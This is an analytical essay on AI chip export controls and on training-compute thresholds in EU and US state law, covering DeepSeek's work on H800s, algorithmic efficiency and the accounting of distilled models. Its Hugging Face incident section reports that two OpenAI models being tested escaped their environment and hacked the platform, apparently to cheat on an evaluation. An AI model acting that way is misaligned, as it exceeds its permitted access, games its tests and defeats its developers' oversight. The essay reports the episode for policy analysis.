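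Nvidia cut the A800's transfer rate by a third and the H800's by more than half, which put both well below the threshold, whereas the hog farms stopped just below theirs. But the H800 still had more than three times the threshold level of processing performance. Whether the cuts lowered the risk depends on how much the slower links impede AI training.

### What slower links cost

Suppose one training step takes 10 milliseconds of calculation, followed by 4 milliseconds of communication at 900 GB/s. At 400 GB/s the communication takes 9 milliseconds, so the step takes 19 milliseconds instead of 14. If engineers can have the chips communicate about one batch of data while they calculate on another, the step takes about 10 milliseconds at either speed. An analyst quoted by Reuters called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. That is true of software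 written for faster links, but engineers can rewrite the software so that communication and calculation overlap.

The best public evidence comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, and its chat version performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

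*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers adapted to the H800. The chips sat in servers of eight. They communicated within a server over NVLink, the connections that Nvidia had slowed, and between servers over InfiniBand, a network that was slower still. One common way to divide the work, tensor parallelism, splits individual calculations among several chips, which then have to combine their results at every layer of the model. DeepSeek avoided it during training because the H800's links made it inefficient.

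The engineers also changed how data moved through the model. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and most of its layers send each token (a word or piece of a word) to 8 of 256 small networks called experts. Those eight experts could be on eight different servers, but DeepSeek limited each token to four. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halved the traffic in that direction.

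Even so, communication would have taken about as long as calculation. The engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that ran the two at the same time and removed nearly all of the delay. To do this, they assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processor units, about 15%, to communication. The slower NVLink probably accounts for only part of that 15%, because much of the traffic ran between servers, over links that Nvidia had not slowed.

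DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check on the total loss. The model needed about 250 billion operations per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Dividing by the 2.664 million GPU-hours of the main training stage gives about 386 trillion operations per second per chip, or 39% of the H800's 16-bit maximum. Developers with unrestricted chips often achieve about the same percentage. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because it did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast.

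DeepSeek-V3's low training cost is weaker evidence about the effect of the H800's slower chip-to-chip links than it may seem. Llama 3.1 405B needs nearly ten times as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3, so most of the saving came from DeepSeek-V3's design, which would also have saved money on H100s.

### Signs that the controls did bind

DeepSeek had designed its network for up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A full cluster would have had eight times the computing capacity, which DeepSeek could have used for larger models or more experiments.

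These statements show that export controls constrained DeepSeek, but not that the slower links did. Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company could buy as many H800s as Nvidia would sell it. The shortage more likely came from the stricter October 2023 rule, which stopped those sales.

Slower links matter more for some uses than for others. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek-V3, running over InfiniBand, could generate at most about 67 tokens a second for each user. On a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips at high speed, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Nvidia also greatly reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers, the high-precision format that scientists use to simulate physical processes. Nuclear weapons design needs this precision, while AI training hardly needs it. The redesign may therefore have considerably reduced the risk from weapons simulation while leaving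 most of the risk from AI.

### The 2023 revision

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips below the thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revision dropped the transfer rate as a measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that measure. The new test used total processing performance, calculated much as before, and performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

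A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total was at least 4,800, or if its total was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A middle tier covered chips with totals from 2,400 to 4,800 and densities from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with totals of at least 1,600 and densities from 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could send these to China without a licence if they notified the Bureau first and it did not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their total was below 4,800.

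The Bureau added a density limit so that a buyer could not replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer divides an 800-square-millimetre chip with a total of 4,800 into three equal parts. Each part has a total of only 1,600, but its density is still 6, so it needs a licence. Four parts with totals of 1,200 would avoid the licence requirement, but they would need more connections between them.

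Both the A800 and the H800 had totals above 4,800. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) concluded that they now appeared to be banned, and interpreted the revision as a warning to chip designers against making special versions for China, since the rules would be changed to cover them. But sales had lasted about a year, and the buyers kept their chips. DeepSeek published its model, trained on H800s, more than a year after the revision.

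### The H20

Nvidia designed another chip for China anyway, the H20. Its total processing performance is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the middle tier begins, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would also have put it in that tier. Its processing performance is only 15% of the H100's, a much deeper cut than any in the A800 or H800. Because the rule no longer counted the transfer rate, Nvidia could restore that to 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory) of 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Neither version of the rule had counted memory bandwidth.

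The H20 was a real reduction in training capability. Matching the arithmetic capacity of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, far more electricity, and more connections to manage. A rich buyer could still do it, since the thresholds apply to each chip, not to how many a company owns. However, the H20 is about as large as an H100, so this buyer would pay for nearly seven times as much silicon to do the same work.

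Running a language model is different because the model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's numerical settings from memory. For a model with 70 billion settings of one byte each, this reading takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and about 21 on an H100. The arithmetic takes only about half a millisecond on the H20. For a single user, the H20 could therefore generate about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48.

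The H100 is better at serving many users at once, because a chip can read the model's settings once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each one. On the same assumptions, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and an H100 at nearly 300. Long conversations narrow the gap, since the chip has to read a separate record of each one from memory. The H20 is therefore weak for training but good for some of the work of running models, and the Bureau's stated concerns included the use of AI systems as well as their development.

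The risks from training models and from running them also overlap. Many recent models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and is trained to favor the successful ones. Zhao and colleagues identify the speed of producing those answers as a critical bottleneck. H20s could produce the answers while fewer, faster chips updated the model. The H20 therefore lowered the risk from training large models from scratch, left much of the risk from running them, and reduced the risk from reinforcement learning by less than one would expect from its processing score.

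The US government halted H20 exports in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed that the new licence requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or transfer rate, which the 2023 test had left out. Three months later, the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Licences for chips above the thresholds

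Since then, policy has moved from redesigned chips to licensed sales of more powerful ones. In January 2026 the US government began considering applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and its memory is larger and faster. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the sales were subject to security conditions and a 25% tariff, which applied when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

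The US approved far more AI chips for export to China than were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026 for Nvidia and AMD chips, which the records listed as approved but not shipped. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

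ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of H200 chips in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Keeping the chips abroad may do little to limit what the companies can train, since their engineers can use data centres abroad over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security had cited Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres as a reason for tightening the rules in 2023. Smuggling is a separate problem because it breaks the rule instead of avoiding it.

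Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but in November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne reports that by then several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That is nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, and the H200s have links more than twice as fast. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them.

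## Training-compute thresholds and better algorithms

Export controls set limits on individual chips, while recent AI laws in the European Union and three American states count the total operations used to train a model, regardless of the number of chips. Nvidia had to reduce a chip's link speed or processing power to get it below an export threshold. A developer whose training methods improve can drop below a training-compute threshold without giving anything up, and perhaps without trying to.

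### The laws and what they require

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than that. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

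California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions taking effect a year later, according to National Law Review. It applies to "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarizes as incidents that injure 50 or more people or do $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet objections to the bill.

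New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the final amendments to its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law followed on 6 July, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Takes effect | Main duties above the threshold |
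|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties on these models since August 2025 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; with revenue above $500 million, publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident |
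| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Much the same as New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of developers with revenue above $500 million |

Most of the state duties apply model by model. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final amendments, requires a developer to report critical incidents involving its frontier models and to publish risk assessments of those models. If the same company also sells a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, these duties do not cover it. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

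California's legislators included a finding in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Estimating a model's training compute

A simple formula gives the approximate training compute of a language model:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

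Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the EU threshold and below the American ones.

For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, the formula counts only the parameters used to process each token, about 37 billion out of 671 billion. This gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than the total implied by DeepSeek's own figures, because the formula leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another. Both totals are below the EU threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3 generally outperformed Llama, released five months earlier, in DeepSeek's tests, despite using about a tenth of Llama's training compute.

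### Why legislators chose compute

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and other researchers at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably with scale. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. For models of a suitable size, loss fell by about 11% with every tenfold increase in training compute, across many orders of magnitude. Later models trained with more compute also did better at coding, exams and other practical tasks, though less predictably.

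Nobody can measure dangerous capabilities precisely, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a proxy that governments use for capability and risk. The paper points out that these thresholds can trigger an audit before training starts, because a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data in advance, while tests of a finished model come too late for that. A threshold also spares developers with smaller training runs the full regulatory burden.

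Compute was a sensible way to compare models built at about the same time by similar methods, but a fixed compute threshold is a much weaker limit on danger than a chemical threshold. A tank cannot release more chlorine than it holds, whereas no known law of nature limits how capable a model developers can train with 10^26 operations. Naval tonnage is a closer comparison, because welding let German shipyards build a stronger warship with the same tonnage. But they built only three such ships in seven years, while AI developers continually find new ways to save compute and use them in their next models.

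### How a capability comes to need less compute

Some gains in efficiency come from dividing the same compute differently between model size and training data. In 2022 Google DeepMind's researchers compared two of its language models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the data, and used about 6 × 10^23. Chinchilla did better on most tasks, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. A developer who knew this could match Gopher with less compute.

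Mixture-of-experts designs save compute by using only a small part of the model for each token. Developers also remove duplicates and junk from the training data and add more worked mathematics and code, so the model learns more from each token. Distillation can save still more, because the student model benefits from the compute somebody else used to train the teacher model.

Cutting the cost of training does not always reduce the number of operations (FLOP). DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers, for example, saved chip time but left the number of operations the same. The state laws count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot escape them by changing the format of its numbers. To bring a model below the threshold without losing capability, the developer has to train it with fewer operations.

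### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60 times a year. This means that the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability falls each year to between a third and a sixtieth of what it was the year before. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, but the estimates come from earlier work by several researchers.

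The low figure matches a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling formula that allowed each operation to become more productive over time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to compute efficiency improving by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

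The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher, who in 2025 estimated "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. There are several reasons why this kind of estimate comes out higher:

- It measures capability by scores on benchmarks. Data rich in mathematics and code can raise those scores a great deal while hardly improving a model's predictions of ordinary text.
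- It looks at the most economical recent models, some of which learned from the outputs of larger ones. The larger model's compute does not appear in the smaller one's total.
- A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, and often knows roughly how the leader reached it.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on a model's scale. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements and attributed most of the gain since 2012 to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so small models had gained much less than large ones. If this holds for newer methods, no single rate of progress applies to both a university's small model and a frontier developer's large one.

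Catch-up progress is the more relevant measure for judging a legal threshold, because it shows how soon a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it. But estimates of it can easily go wrong, as the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 shows. A tenfold reduction in training compute over five months would extrapolate to about 250-fold over a year, yet much of the gap reflects the two companies' different design choices rather than progress made during those months.

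If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a capability by a constant factor g each year, then after t months the capability needs its original compute divided by g^(t/12). The compute needed falls tenfold in 12 ÷ log10(g) months.

| Progress per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Monthly cut that keeps a threshold at the same capability |
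|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9% |
| 10 times | 12 months | 10^24 | 17% |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 29% |

These are extrapolations, and the last row assumes that a very fast rate continues for two years. But even the slowest rate is fast compared with the pace of legislation. At that rate, what took 10^26 operations when SB 53 came into force would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by January 2028, when many of the Illinois duties begin.

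Barnett warns that regulating AI through compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would do about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of 3 each year, a model that initially needed 10^26 operations would come within that card's reach in roughly nine years. At a factor of 60 a year, it would take about two and a half years. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and concludes that a government trying to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

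Proposals for international agreements differ widely on where to set limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a threshold. Their outright bans on training start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the lowest threshold for monitoring or licensing is 10^22 FLOP. At a rate of 10 times a year, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest bans equals three years of progress.

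### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these were at the frontier. This is better evidence than any estimate of average progress, because it comes from a developer that knows how much compute its models used. If the statement is right, the threshold that three states use to define a frontier model excludes models that are at the frontier in the ordinary sense.

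McCandlish did not say which models these were or how far below 10^26 they came. A slightly larger successor to a model at 9 × 10^25 would be above the threshold, while successors to one at 2 × 10^25 might stay below it for years. McCandlish also did not say what Anthropic counted. The New York and Illinois texts include later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning, so a base model of 8 × 10^25 with another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would be above the threshold. It is also unclear from the statement how much of the saving came from better algorithms rather than distillation, and whether the threshold had influenced the company's plans.

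Anthropic is probably still subject to the state laws. "Most" suggests that some Claude models used more than 10^26, and a company that has trained one frontier model is a frontier developer. But its duties to assess risks and report incidents would cover only the models above the threshold.

How much protection the public loses depends on what the laws add to a company's own precautions. According to New York's text, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so e in the break-even condition may be small for them. But SB 53 is meant to produce evidence as well as precautions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a law that relies on companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. If a leading model is exempt, the state loses its right to information about one of the systems it most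 needs to understand. The company may still publish that information voluntarily, but it may also stop doing so.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On the estimates above, training that took 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 after 7 to 25 months of algorithmic progress, so the lower threshold would offset about that much progress. It would cover more models, but whether it would cover all the Claude models McCandlish had in mind depends on the totals the statement left out. Continued progress would start to erode the new threshold immediately.

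### Drifting below a threshold and aiming below it

A developer that uses less compute because its methods have improved would have adopted those methods without a threshold, so it is not avoiding the law in the sense used for hog farms and banks. Another developer might cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 to escape the duties. The legal result is the same for both, and so is the risk if the two models are equally capable. Better algorithms completely replace the missing operations, so s is 1 in the inequality for avoidance and no cut in compute lowers the risk.

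The remedy depends on why models fall below the threshold. If better algorithms have reduced the compute they need, lowering the threshold brings them back under the rules until algorithms improve further. If developers are deliberately staying below the threshold, some will stay below the new one too, and regulators need a rule that makes this unprofitable, such as duties that increase gradually with compute.

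Staying just below the threshold would be technically easy. A developer with a model of 500 billion active parameters could stop training at 33 trillion tokens and finish at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes, list four other ways to get frontier capabilities from a training run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. The New York and Illinois definitions partly cover the first method by adding the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning to that of the original run. *Beyond Training* finds that no current threshold regime imposes duties based on compute used after training.

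A leading developer, though, gains little by aiming just below the threshold. Cutting a planned run from 3 × 10^26 to just under 10^26 would give up two thirds of the compute, equivalent to about a year of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year. The company would avoid only some reporting that it may do voluntarily anyway, and few companies in close competition would accept that trade. The incentive is stronger for a developer whose ideal run is only slightly above the threshold, and it would grow if the duties became heavier, as the audits in Illinois may make them.

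Models bunched just below 10^26 would be evidence that developers were aiming to stay under the threshold. No published study appears to have found this, and existing data could hardly show it. The economists who found bunching among hog farms had a census that counted the animals before and after the rule changed. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, but many leading developers no longer disclose their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it from chips, training time or performance. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three. If 20 models were all trained with 9 × 10^25, errors of that size would scatter the estimates between 3 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26, hiding the cluster.

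There are also few models of this size, and most come from a handful of companies. The lack of a cluster just below the threshold in the database is therefore weak evidence that nobody is aiming below it. Regulators could learn more by asking developers, in confidence, how much compute they planned for each run and how much they used. Better algorithms would not easily explain a series of runs cut short just before 10^26.

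### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They exploited a security flaw and were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the episode, though no rule required it to (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

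The threshold responsible was probably the one for harm. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to a model or loss of control over it generally becomes reportable when it leads to injury or damage. New York's similar text gives a more exact list of critical safety incidents:

- theft of a frontier model, or tampering with it, that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
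- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

As far as is known, the Hugging Face hack injured nobody, so the nearest fit is the last item on the list, which requires no injury. But that item requires the model to have deceived its developer, which exploiting a software flaw does not necessarily involve, and the episode would also have to show a higher risk of catastrophe. The item also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so people could dispute whether it covers an incident that began in an evaluation.

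The changes that OpenAI requested in August suggest that compute is a less likely explanation. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. If the two models had been exempt because their training used too little compute, these changes would not have brought them under the law. The models' stage of development may have contributed to the gap, since one of these changes addresses it. The revenue test was not the obstacle, because all frontier developers must report critical incidents, whatever their revenue.

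If this explanation is right, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have made the hack reportable. A separate weakness of the harm threshold is that it excludes near misses. A model that breaks into another company's systems and happens to hurt nobody has shown the same dangerous ability as one that breaks into a hospital's systems and hurts people. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill.

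California's recommendations of November 2026 address both weaknesses. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during and after training, and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also call for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, regardless of how much compute they use to train their models. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

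### Compute as a first filter

Critics have long wanted to abandon compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Defenders mostly accept that the relationship changes, but think compute still helps decide which models deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training*, for example, describes thresholds as a useful "pre-screen" for models that may be highly capable.

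A first filter should miss few dangerous models, even if it catches some harmless ones, because a closer look will clear the harmless ones but nobody will look again at those it missed. This favors a low threshold with light duties just above it, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests. The EU's system is closer to a filter than the American ones, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 and a developer can contest the presumption above it. In the New York and Illinois texts, the number is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a capable model below it falls outside the definition.

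Defenders also point out that better algorithms help the largest developers as much as the small ones. A company that triples its efficiency will often train a stronger model with the same compute. In a 2023 paper on compute efficiency, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets the leaders reach new ones. If new dangers appear first in the largest training runs, a threshold that covers those runs gives governments some warning before the same abilities spread to smaller developers. By this reasoning, the threshold might even rise over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that the 10^26 threshold is meant to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

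The disagreement is partly about what a threshold is for. A threshold that rises with the largest training runs can identify the leading models, but as a given dangerous capability takes less compute to achieve, models that have it will fall below the threshold. If a government wants to require the same tests for every model that can help make a biological weapon, it needs a threshold that falls over time. McCandlish's disclosure weakens even the case for using a rising threshold to identify the leading models, because some of those in 2026 were apparently not trained with the most compute.

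Governments can lower a threshold, and some laws provide for it. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure without a new act of parliament. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027. New York's regulator has to publish a report every year from January 2028 that includes any recommended changes to the law, and the first such report in Illinois is due by January 2029. In the two years between the Illinois law taking effect and that deadline, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen ninefold at the slowest of the three rates and a hundredfold at 10 times a year. The legislature would then still have to amend the law.

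Lower thresholds cover smaller developers. At DeepSeek's efficiency and its assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $144 million. A run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford, and a run of 10^24 about $1.4 million. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, but they show how quickly the number of regulated developers could grow as the threshold falls. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about OpenAI's proposals, warned that OpenAI's competitors may find it harder than OpenAI to pay for stricter security.

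The revenue test in the state laws deals with part of this problem. If California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 and kept the revenue test at $500 million, a small company above the compute threshold would have to publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical incidents, but it would not need a full safety framework. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. A start-up with little revenue and an efficient training method could build a model as dangerous as a large company's and face only the lighter requirements.

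## Distilled models and what the law counts

A start-up can get a capable model cheaply by distilling a larger company's model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Training the student takes little compute, so whether it falls below a legal threshold depends on how much of the teacher's compute the law counts toward the student's total.

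### How a student learns from a teacher

The word "distillation" has two meanings, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* separates. In the technical sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The developer runs the same passage through both models, compares the two sets of probabilities, and adjusts the student's parameters to bring its set closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the mismatch is

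L = −Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Training on raw text uses the same formula, except that p_T is 1 for the token the writer used and 0 for the others. Suppose three words could follow a sentence, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The teacher gives the student all three probabilities at once, while the student would need many similar passages of raw text to work them out, because each passage shows only one word. This is one reason a student learns more per operation from a teacher than from raw text.

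Most people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training on text written by a stronger model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for this. The developer needs only the stronger model's answers, which are usually available through its online service. These answers can still teach more than raw text, because they often show the working and the developer can discard the bad ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from Alibaba.

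A student usually acquires only part of its teacher's knowledge, because it has fewer parameters in which to store facts. It also learns only what its examples show. If the examples are all mathematics, it will learn little of the teacher's chemistry, and if the developer leaves out examples of the teacher refusing requests, the student will not learn to refuse.

### One student under three counting rules

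An article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter identifies three uses of compute in making a distilled model: training the teacher, running it to produce the training signal, and training the student.

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 40 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with 500 billion active parameters generated 1 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes only about two operations per active parameter, because the teacher's parameters are not updated, so this adds 2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion, or 10^24 FLOP. Training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

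| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student's training and the teacher's writing | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 2.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Including the compute the teacher used to generate text nearly doubles the student's total but leaves it well below every threshold. Adding the compute used to train the teacher puts the student above all of them and accounts for about 99% of the final total.

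Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for the broadest count because narrow accounting would encourage developers to move compute into exempt activities. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the training of R1, the DeepSeek model that served as its teacher. The example is weaker for compute than it looks, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model. The Epoch AI article puts the reinforcement learning for an early version of R1 at about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. Adding that would raise V3's total from about 3.7 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^24, still less than half the EU threshold. Counting the teacher makes a large difference only when the teacher is much larger than the student or comes from another developer.

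### What the rules count today

In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) adopted something close to the middle rule. A developer must count the operations used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including data it later discards, but not those used to train a parent model for distillation. Under these rules, the example student is well below 10^25 operations, though the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

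Counting discarded data can push a model over the threshold. If the teacher wrote 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, the writing would take 10^25 operations and the total would be 1.12 × 10^25, above the threshold. But the Commission exempts the generation of publicly accessible data, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The developer could apparently bring its total back down to 1.2 × 10^24 by publishing the data, without changing the model. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, but they suggest counting anything that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months.

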